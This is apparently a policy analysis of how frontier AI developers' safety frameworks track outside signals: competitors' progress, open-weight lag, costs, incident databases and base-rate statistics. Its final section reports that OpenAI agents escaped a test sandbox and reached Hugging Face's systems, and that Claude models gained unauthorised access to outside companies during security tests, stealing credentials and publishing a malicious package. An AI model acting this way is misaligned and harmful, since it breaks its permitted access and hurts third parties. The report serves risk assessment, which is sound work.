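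Suppose Meta is training a model that it expects to be about as capable as three models other companies already have on the market. Those three are the reference class. If, halfway through training, Meta's model is much better at hacking than they are, that triggers further tests. If one of the three suddenly improved, this procedure would not require Meta to re-examine a model it had already released.

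Meta considers outside incidents later, when it assesses a model's residual risk before release. This assessment incorporates "reported incidents from other relevant models", so if a gang had used one of the three models to break into a hospital, Meta should take that into account. Meta says it does consider such incidents, whereas Google DeepMind lists this as something it could do. Meta also says its incident response programme identifies incidents from both internal and external sources. But it doesn't explain how many incidents would change a decision, or how serious they would have to be.

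This omission stands out because Meta gives numbers elsewhere. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. If the model does better in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and moves on to harder tests. For biology, one illustrative requirement is that a model refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to trick it.

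The figures for biology are roughly what Stelling and colleagues had found missing. No company in their study scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse. Meta allows for raising the target, but its stated reasons are the model's capabilities and how it will be released. Meta could add a third reason, such as a rise in attempted attacks, without changing the rest of the procedure.

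Meta comes closest to a complete external indicator in a footnote about the speed of AI progress. Among other risks, it is concerned that AI development could accelerate until new abilities appear faster than it can test for them. It would consider progress substantially faster than in the past if a model "saturates" new public benchmarks within six months of their release, meaning roughly that it scores so high that the tests stop being informative. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. A model that Meta judges to contribute substantially to this danger undergoes further analysis, including a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

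This gives a signal, a level and a consequence, but the signal is only partly external. Other people publish the benchmarks, but the score seems to be that of the model under assessment, so a competitor's model saturating a benchmark in three months wouldn't count. The signal also depends on how hard the benchmarks are, since models would quickly saturate a series of easy ones even if progress were no faster than before.

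Meta also commits more broadly to monitor how "the AI ecosystem is evolving" and to update its framework based on what it observes, at least every twelve months. It may add new catastrophic outcomes to its list if changes in the threat landscape make new kinds of attackers relevant. It also promises to update a model's preparedness report promptly after any "change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment". A surge in attacks would seem to qualify, though Meta's two examples, a major incident involving the model and a release that lets the model do more than before, both concern its own model.

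The new framework would probably score more than 25% on criterion 2.2.1.3, because it lists other companies' models and reported incidents among the things Meta considers. It would still fall well short of full marks, because only the footnote gives a number for anything resembling an outside signal.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 0% score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment period had closed. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 moves away from commitments to pause unilaterally. Without the pause that Campos and colleagues call for, a developer could learn from outside evidence that its safeguards were no longer good enough and still be free to continue.

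Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework. The first version, which OpenAI labelled a beta, strongly emphasized finding "unknown unknowns", meaning new categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge. OpenAI removed this emphasis from version 2. Searching for new kinds of risk would have given the company an ongoing reason to look beyond its own list of tests, though it is different from tracking a known risk.

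The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored both allow the company to consider competitors' weaker protections when setting its own safeguards. Neither company got any credit for an outside signal that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

The table below lists the outside signals in each framework, the level at which each signal matters, and the company's response. Entries marked "as scored" rely on the study by Stelling and colleagues.

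| Company and framework | Outside signal | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Attempted misuse of models at the same capability level | "High (or low)" likelihood, with no number | Stronger or weaker safeguards, if assessors consider it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Rate of progress, without saying whose | When the safety buffer is "no longer adequate" | May test more often or move alert thresholds |
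| Meta, version 2 | Reported incidents from other relevant models | None | Included in the assessment of residual risk before release |
| Meta, version 2 | Performance of the reference class, as a yardstick for Meta's own model | None | Further tests of Meta's model |
| Meta, version 2 | Time a model takes to saturate new public benchmarks (partly external) | Six months or less, for at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields | Further analysis and a safety case, if Meta judges that the model contributes substantially to the danger |
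| Amazon, as scored | "Evolving (and potentially new) threats" | None | Thresholds and tests take them into account |
| G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere, as scored | Bare acknowledgement | None credited | None credited |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, as scored (since replaced) | None credited | None credited | None credited |
| OpenAI, version 2, as scored | None credited | None credited | None credited |
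| xAI, Magic and Naver, as scored | None credited | None credited | None credited |

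## How can a developer track other developers' progress and published research?

Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, but that comparison doesn't track the whole field over time. Organisations that do track the whole field combine many tests into one scale, because the best models eventually become too capable for any single test to measure, as has happened with Cybench.

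### The frontier on a common scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining scores from many benchmarks, or standardised tests. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which Epoch AI estimates from the results of models that took overlapping sets of tests. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then roughly

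σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, a model at 160 would score 88%, one at 170 would score 98%, and one at 180 would score 99.8%. The step from 170 to 180 is as large as the step from 150 to 160, but it adds less than two percentage points to the score. Epoch AI needs results from harder benchmarks to measure that step.

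Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Some of these come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. It estimates all the scores together, so an old model's score can shift slightly when new results come in.

The frontier is the best score any model has reached. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Epoch AI still gave the rate as 14 points a year in a summary it updated on 5 November 2026. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, lists the current top score as 174.

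A developer can use the trend to convert a gap in points into time. At 14 points a year, a model seven points below the frontier is about six months behind. But a general score can mislead a developer worried about one danger, because a highly specialised model may score low overall and still be very capable in its field. For hacking, Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

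### How far behind are open-weight models?

The second measure is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model. Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on the day being measured. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index.

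"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. A developer can use the four-month figure to estimate when a capability might be freely available, and the six-month figure to estimate when it probably is.

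*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is the most detailed comparison for hacking. AISI gave two Chinese models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

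AISI also tested the models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through by itself. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time, so DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on this range. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence, since it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

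Both models did better than the open-weight models AISI had tested through most of 2025, which were 6 to 10 months behind. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, is a little less alarming. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI in October 2026, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

Other tests give different estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found it eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the blogger yaroslavvb used a different general index and found that a closed model had first matched GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier.

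| Measured by | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including non-public tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its results | Tests DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
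| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the leading models range from two to eight months, depending on the tests. A developer that used a two-month estimate this spring and an eight-month estimate this autumn would conclude that open-weight models were falling further behind, when only the method had changed. It would do better to choose one method that suits the risk it is monitoring and use it each time.

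### When a closed model's access controls stop working

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking skill in January. Its developer checks who the users are, watches for misuse and bans suspicious accounts. If the lag is four to seven months, a downloadable model will reach the same level between May and August. The controls will still prevent people from misusing the developer's own model after that, but they will no longer keep the capability from an attacker, who can download the other one. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. (Whether the developer should then loosen its own safeguards is a separate question.)

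Now suppose the same model also becomes dangerous in biology in January. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. If the lag in biology were 12 months, a made-up figure, the access controls would matter until the following January. A developer that applied the cyber lag to biology would expect the capability to become freely available five to eight months before it did. If the lag were two months, the capability would be freely available in March, and a developer that expected to have until May would act too late.

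The calculation also assumes that future models will catch up as fast as past ones did. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open-weight models will repeat them on the same schedule. The first evidence suggests they may be slower. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models. On Epoch AI's general index, however, Kimi K3 was only five points behind the best closed model when it came out, compared with an average gap of eight points earlier in the year. A developer watching only the general index would have thought that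 the hacking gap was closing too.

### The price of a fixed capability

Once a capability is available, its price limits who can use it and how often. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a yearly factor of 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance. Its estimate for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions was 40.

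The difference matters for planning. If an attempt at a long simulated attack costs $85 today, in a year it would cost $17 at the slowest of these rates and about $2 at the GPT-4 rate. The rates probably differ partly because *The Price of Progress* uses the cost of running a whole benchmark, while Epoch AI used the price per million tokens. A newer model may cost less per token but write many more tokens, so the price per token can fall faster than the cost of completing a task. Epoch AI also cautioned that the steepest falls in its data were recent and might not last.

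The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that when a model needs a lot of computing power to answer, the cost is lasting, because users pay it each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that this may be overstated, since the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. If Ord is closer to the truth, the most expensive attacks will stay out of reach of poorer criminals for longer.

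The most useful price measure for a developer is the cost per completed task in the relevant field. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a fall by a factor of 2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a fall by a factor of 45. AISI used advertised prices and notes that real costs may vary. The two falls differ widely even though the same testers measured them on the same kind of task, so a single annual rate is unlikely to be much use. The developer could instead record each quarter which public model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks at the lowest cost, and what that cost is.

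Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run at home, on a consumer graphics card, match a given frontier model's performance within a year. In the example above, an attacker might not even need to rent a server by the following January.

### Research that changes an old model

Published research can make an existing model more dangerous, so a developer that tracks only new models can miss changes in risk. For example, research can lead to better scaffolds or cheaper fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples. Cheaper fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because people who have a model's weights can often use fine-tuning to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. If a paper described a way to do this at a tenth of the cost, more people could afford it, even for models released long before. In biology, researchers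 also build specialised models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A general chatbot that can operate one of these as a tool gains some of the specialised model's skill without any retraining.

Research also affects who can build a capable model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that costs $60 million in computing to train this year would cost about $10 million next year, even if computing got no cheaper. More companies could then afford to train one, and some of them might publish its weights.

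Defensive research can lower the risk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, a sign that AI is finding them at scale. A fix protects users only once they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the weakness is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. So for software that people update slowly, a burst of defensive work could raise the risk for a few weeks before lowering it.

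### Turning papers into an indicator

A developer would learn more from testing whether the methods in relevant papers work than from counting the papers published each month, because the count would mostly reflect how many researchers work in the field.

The developer could choose an old model, a private set of tasks and a fixed number of tokens per task. Every few months, its staff would pick the techniques with the largest reported gains from new research and rerun the old model on the tasks using them. Since the model and the tasks stay the same, any rise in the score would come from the techniques. An open-weight model is a good choice because nobody can withdraw it or quietly change it. A second run with a fixed budget in dollars would also reflect falling prices.

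Suppose the old model solves 48% of the tasks with January's tools and 59% with July's. That 11-point gain in six months would exceed the ten-point safety buffer from the earlier Cybench example, even without a new model. A developer that tests twice a year would then know that its buffer was too small.

McFadyen and colleagues measured a related gain, from larger token budgets. The proposed indicator would instead hold the budget fixed and update the tools.

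The method could underestimate progress if the old model is too weak to use new tools, many of which are designed for newer models. Running the developer's current model alongside it would help. To measure defences, the developer could keep a set of attacks that an old model carried out successfully and record how many still succeed against up-to-date software. It could also track how many days a published fix takes to reach most users.

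### What the measures miss

Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as "unreleased" and gives it no score. Claude Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps AISI has seen, is also missing from Epoch AI's September 2026 table of scored models. The published figures therefore probably understate the lag between the best closed model, released or not, and the best open-weight model. A competitor's much more capable unreleased model would still pose a risk, because someone could steal it or it could escape.

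Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a model can do. If the questions end up in the model's training data, or its developer optimises heavily for a particular test, the score will rise more than the model's skill. This seems to affect open-weight models more than closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

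To protect the questions in private tests, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version and make the gap look too large. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its tests before seeing any results. That was a sensible precaution for an agency whose duties include assessing the state of international AI competition, according to NIST, its parent institute.

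CAISI's analysis works much like Epoch AI's index. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, and models the chance of a correct answer as σ(θ − δ). Each additional 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 12 times as high. That gap is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own tests, which suggested that its model was nearly on par with leading US models.

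Scores also depend on the test harness, the software and settings that testers use to run a model. A comparison between models run in the same harness is therefore more reliable than either model's score. CAISI's scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its scaffolding and its token limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But when it repeated the short hacking tests with 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

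### Help from governments, competitors and forecasts

A developer can learn about others' progress from government institutes, which have access to some information that competitors don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems directly with the companies that make them, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a way to find and fix weaknesses before the systems reach many people. AISI then publishes the overall trends. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. In chemistry and biology, models first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. A developer could use these figures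 to check whether its own models are typical, but not to learn which competitor is ahead or what that competitor plans to release.

Developers can also tell each other what they have found, most obviously through the Frontier Model Forum. A company that discovered a dangerous skill in an unreleased model could warn the other members without publishing the details. But it would have commercial reasons to stay quiet, especially if the warning revealed how far ahead it was. Members would also need another way to reach companies outside the Forum, including the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

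Forecasts can give a developer more time to prepare, but their record is mixed. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected that the frontier score would be about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. If Globaia's figure of 174 is right, the result was at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the central trend. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI re-estimates its scale as it adds results, and Globaia gives GPT-4's first version a score four points lower than Epoch AI's September table does.

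Sudden changes in the trend are harder to predict. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Extending the 6-point-a-year trend for older models to June 2026 would have given a top score of about 144, but the actual top score was 162.

Forecasts based on the open-weight lag would have had smaller errors, but dangerous ones, because they would have predicted that open-weight models would catch up too late. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a developer relying on AISI's 2025 range of 6 to 10 months would have expected an open-weight model to match it on short hacking tasks between August and December, but GLM-5.2 did so in June.

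## What can incident records say about changing base rates?

Tests of public models show what attackers could do with AI. To learn how often people actually attack (the base rate), and whether that rate is going up or down, a developer needs records of past cases. Several organisations keep records of AI incidents, but most collect news stories, so their totals are hard to use as rates.

### The AI Incident Database

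The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit reports, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include the case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors keep adding older cases, so the 2025 figure will probably grow.

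The database's quarterly summaries give more recent figures. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026. Atherton's three previous roundups, starting with August to October 2025, covered 101, 108 and 109 entries. Atherton warns against treating the entries as a measure of how often harm occurs, so the 36% rise in the latest quarter may not reflect a similar rise in AI incidents.

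Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched local media for earlier cases that the international press had missed. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the group for political influence operations. Someone tracking that group would see an apparent surge in political manipulation that came largely from one person's decision to search Kosovo's media.

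An incident can also be recorded long after it happened. The same batch includes a deepfake investment scam that the database dates to 2020 and a wrongful arrest from 2021. Several cases involving AI agents in late July 2026 missed the cutoff and will appear in the next roundup.

The bigger problem for a developer worried about severe harm is that the total includes incidents unrelated to it. One of the 148 entries is about a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college's ceremony. Only 11 fall under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse", and some of those are accidents, such as an agent that tried to delete its user's emails. At least two describe ransomware or extortion. A developer would need such cases to estimate the base rate of AI-assisted ransomware, but there are too few to show a trend.

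### The OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that relies on software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could cause harm) and unrelated events. Another model looks for entries that describe the same event and merges them.

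This produces much larger numbers. The public page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 18,547 incidents and hazards in late October 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. The total grew by roughly 1,500 in five weeks, or over 40 a day, while the methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Some of the growth may come from older cases, which the OECD is reprocessing with its current method. Stanford HAI counted only incidents, not hazards, and found a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, or 14 a day.

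Many hazards are just plans or warnings. In October the monitor listed a company's plan to launch self-driving cars in Madrid in 2027 and the London police's plan to use facial recognition at a football match. These may be worth knowing about, but a developer that counted them as harmful events would overestimate the base rate.

The software also groups some stories incorrectly. The OECD collects articles about an event for four days, and warns that later ones are likely to be counted as a separate event. This may be why its monitor has two entries, dated 10 and 11 September, for what seems to be the same Anthropic report on misuse of its models. Duplicates are most likely for stories that stay in the news for weeks, which tend to be about serious incidents. Another entry combines an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

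MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a third project, which uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type, cause and severity. The project finds no cases of its own, so if it and the database both show an increase, the project adds no independent evidence of one.

If the tracker's severity ratings were reliable, a developer could leave out the misread names and count only serious harm. To check the ratings, MIT had two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rate ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. MIT calls this "fair". Some language models scored above 0.31 when compared with the ratings the two reviewers settled on after discussion. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but if experts disagree this much about severity, a modest rise in "severe"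 incidents could come from a change of rater. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, which is the right approach because applying them only to new cases would create a false trend.

### Threat reports and crime statistics

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. According to the OECD monitor's summary, Anthropic's September 2026 report covered Iranian military users, Russian groups and Yemen's Houthis, as well as attempts to get help with missile guidance and biological weapons. Journalists could not have found most such cases, because the evidence is in the company's logs. The reports can also include blocked attempts, which rarely make the news.

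However, the number of cases in a threat report depends on how hard the company looks and how many cases it chooses to publish. If it hired twice as many investigators and they found twice as many spies, the actual number of spies might not have changed. Like the logs it is based on, the report leaves out people who use other models.

Police forces and insurers count ransomware attacks whether or not the criminals used AI. This makes general crime statistics useful for base rates, since the rate of attacks on hospitals, for example, should include those carried out with older tools. But the statistics can't show how much of a change in the rate is due to AI. To estimate this, a developer could pay investigators to examine a random sample of, say, 50 attacks a year for signs of AI use, using the same method each time. The investigators would still miss cases in which the AI left no trace.

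Vulnerability databases record weaknesses in software but contain little information about how often criminals exploit them. In October 2026 the OECD monitor listed two critical flaws that security companies had used AI to find in PHP, software that runs on about 70% of websites. These would add two to a count of vulnerabilities, whether they led to no attacks or to thousands. Because defenders now use AI to search for flaws, the count could rise sharply even as software becomes safer.

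### Why a count is not a rate

A rate is a count divided by something, such as years or uses. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If, hypothetically, people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. No public source counts all uses of AI, so it's hard to tell whether incidents per use fell.

The right divisor for incident counts depends on the question. Incidents per use would show whether AI systems are becoming safer to use. But a risk tolerance such as "less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage" concerns the total harm in a year, so a rising total matters to a developer applying it even if the rate per use is falling.

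The OECD instead divides by the amount of AI news. According to its monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses shares to find which of 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, are getting more or less coverage. This helps correct for growth in AI coverage overall. It doesn't measure safety, because a surge in stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share of incidents without preventing any.

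News coverage introduces other biases. According to the AI Incident Database's blog, outlets consider what interests their readers, and Stanford HAI finds the database skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility cases. A ransomware attack on a large American hospital is therefore more likely to be recorded than one on a small clinic in Bolivia, and an attack may never be recorded if the victim quietly pays the ransom.

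The records also contain far more successful attacks than failed ones. If successful attacks rise from 10 to 20, attackers may have made twice as many attempts or doubled their success rate. A developer would want to know which, because a higher success rate may mean that AI is helping attackers more than the developer's tests suggested, while more attempts by equally skilled attackers may have nothing to do with AI.

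Surveys avoid some of these problems because they start from a known number of respondents. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents probably became more common because affected organisations had more of them on average. The survey excludes China, and respondents can only report incidents they know about.

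### Correcting for under-reporting

A developer that knows what share of incidents are reported can estimate the true number by dividing the number of reports by that share. In an invented example, reports of AI-assisted attacks rise from 20 in one year to 50 in the next. If 20% of attacks were reported in the first year, there were 20 / 0.20 = 100 attacks. If better reporting raised the share to 40% in the second year, there were 50 / 0.40 = 125. Attacks rose by 25% while reports rose by 150%.

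Analysts have to remove duplicate reports first. If ten of the 50 reports repeated other cases, the second year had 40 / 0.40 = 100 attacks, and there was no increase.

The weakness of this method is that nobody knows the share. The table keeps the first year at 100 attacks and shows how the estimate for the second year changes with the share assumed.

| Share of attacks reported in the second year | Estimated attacks | Change from the first year |
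|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | Up 150% |
| 30% | 167 | Up 67% |
| 40% | 125 | Up 25% |
| 50% | 100 | None |
| 60% | 83 | Down 17% |

The same 50 reports could reflect a surge in incidents, a decline, or anything in between, depending on the share of incidents that gets reported. That share is likely to change over the next few years, as new legal duties to report incidents take effect and journalists get better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

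One way to estimate the share of attacks that are reported is to ask a random sample of companies whether they were attacked and whether they told anyone. Ecologists use another method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one database has 60 attacks, another has 50, and 20 are in both. The second database contains 20 of the first one's 60, or a third, so it presumably contains about a third of all attacks, which makes the total about 150.

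This method works only if the two sources find cases independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the press, so they overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimate would be too low. Police records and a developer's logs would be a better pair, if the developer could match cases between them.

### When nothing has happened yet

Safety frameworks mainly address disasters that have rarely or never happened. An empty incident record still provides some information, but less than people tend to assume.

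If a kind of catastrophe happens at a steady average rate of r times a year, the chance of 30 years without one is e^(−30r). This chance is 5% when r is 0.10 and lower when r is higher, so after 30 years without one, statisticians call 0.10 a year the 95% upper limit on the rate. Dividing three by the number of years gives approximately the same limit.

The record alone can't rule out a rate of 10% a year, but that is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. To lower the limit to 1% a year, the tolerance in the earlier Cybench example, the developer would need 300 years without a catastrophe.

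The calculation also assumes that all 30 years were alike. For most of them, attackers had no capable AI models. If only the last three years resemble the present, the upper limit is about one catastrophe a year, which is no use for setting safeguards. A developer must therefore either assume that the older years are still relevant or base its estimate on other evidence, such as expert judgment or more common events that could lead to a catastrophe.

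### Updating a rate that may be changing

The same difficulty arises when there have been a few events. Suppose a type of major attack happened twice in 20 years, a rate of 10% a year, and then once more the following year. Simply adding the new year to the old record gives three events in 21 years, or 14% a year.

But if AI has changed how such attacks work, the old record may be a poor guide. The developer could give it a quarter of its weight, so that two events in 20 years count as half an event in five years. Adding the new year, with its one event, gives 1.5 events in six years, or 25% a year.

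Statisticians call the reasoning behind this a gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part describes how many events to expect if they happen independently at a steady rate. At 10% a year, for example, about 90% of years have no event, 9% have one, and fewer than 1% have more. Nobody knows the true rate, so the gamma part is a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is, given the evidence so far. Two numbers determine the curve, and they behave like a count of events and a count of years. The developer updates the curve by adding new events to the first number and new years to the second. The average of the curve is the number of events divided by the number of years, which is why the calculation needs only simple division.

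Giving the old record less weight leaves its average at 10% but spreads the curve over a wider range of rates, so one new year of data moves the estimate further. The estimate is also less certain. With full weight, the model gives a 90% chance that the rate is between 4% and 30% a year. With a quarter of the weight, that range is 3% to 65%.

| Weight given to the old record | Calculation | Events per year |
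|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 / 21 | 0.14 |
| Half | 2 / 11 | 0.18 |
| A quarter | 1.5 / 6 | 0.25 |
| A tenth | 1.2 / 3 | 0.40 |
| None | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |

The new event can't settle which row is right. About one year in ten would include an attack even if nothing had changed, so a single attack is weak evidence of a higher rate. The choice of weight depends on a judgement about how much the world has changed, which the measures of AI progress can inform. If anyone can now download a model that does work that needed an expert five years ago, records from before that time deserve less weight. Better defences are also a reason to give the old record less weight, but they may have lowered the true rate.

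For common events such as ransomware attacks, a developer can test several weights on ten years of monthly counts and see which would have best predicted each following month. Two or three catastrophes in 20 years are too few for this test, so a developer would do better to calculate the rate with several weights and check whether its decision changes. It should also choose the weights before the next event, because otherwise people could pick whichever weight supports the looser or stricter safeguards they already want.

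Giving past years less weight can make a developer less cautious. If the extra year had been quiet, the full record would give 2 / 21, or 9.5% a year, while giving the earlier years a quarter of the weight would give 0.5 / 6, or 8.3%. A developer that mostly discounts the past will raise its estimate quickly after an attack, but will also lower it sooner when nothing happens.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

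All of these calculations start from known events. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and one of the companies had been unaware of it for months.

The first was OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The attack, which OpenAI covered in a technical report in August, took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

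Anthropic began to review its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). It went through 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that in six of these runs a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, the same one in four cases. The earliest incident was in April. The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* adds that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, notified the organisations by 27 July and informed the public on 30 July.

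The incidents caused limited harm. Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from one company and opened a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets. The Citizen quotes Anthropic as saying the model stopped once it realised the targets were real.

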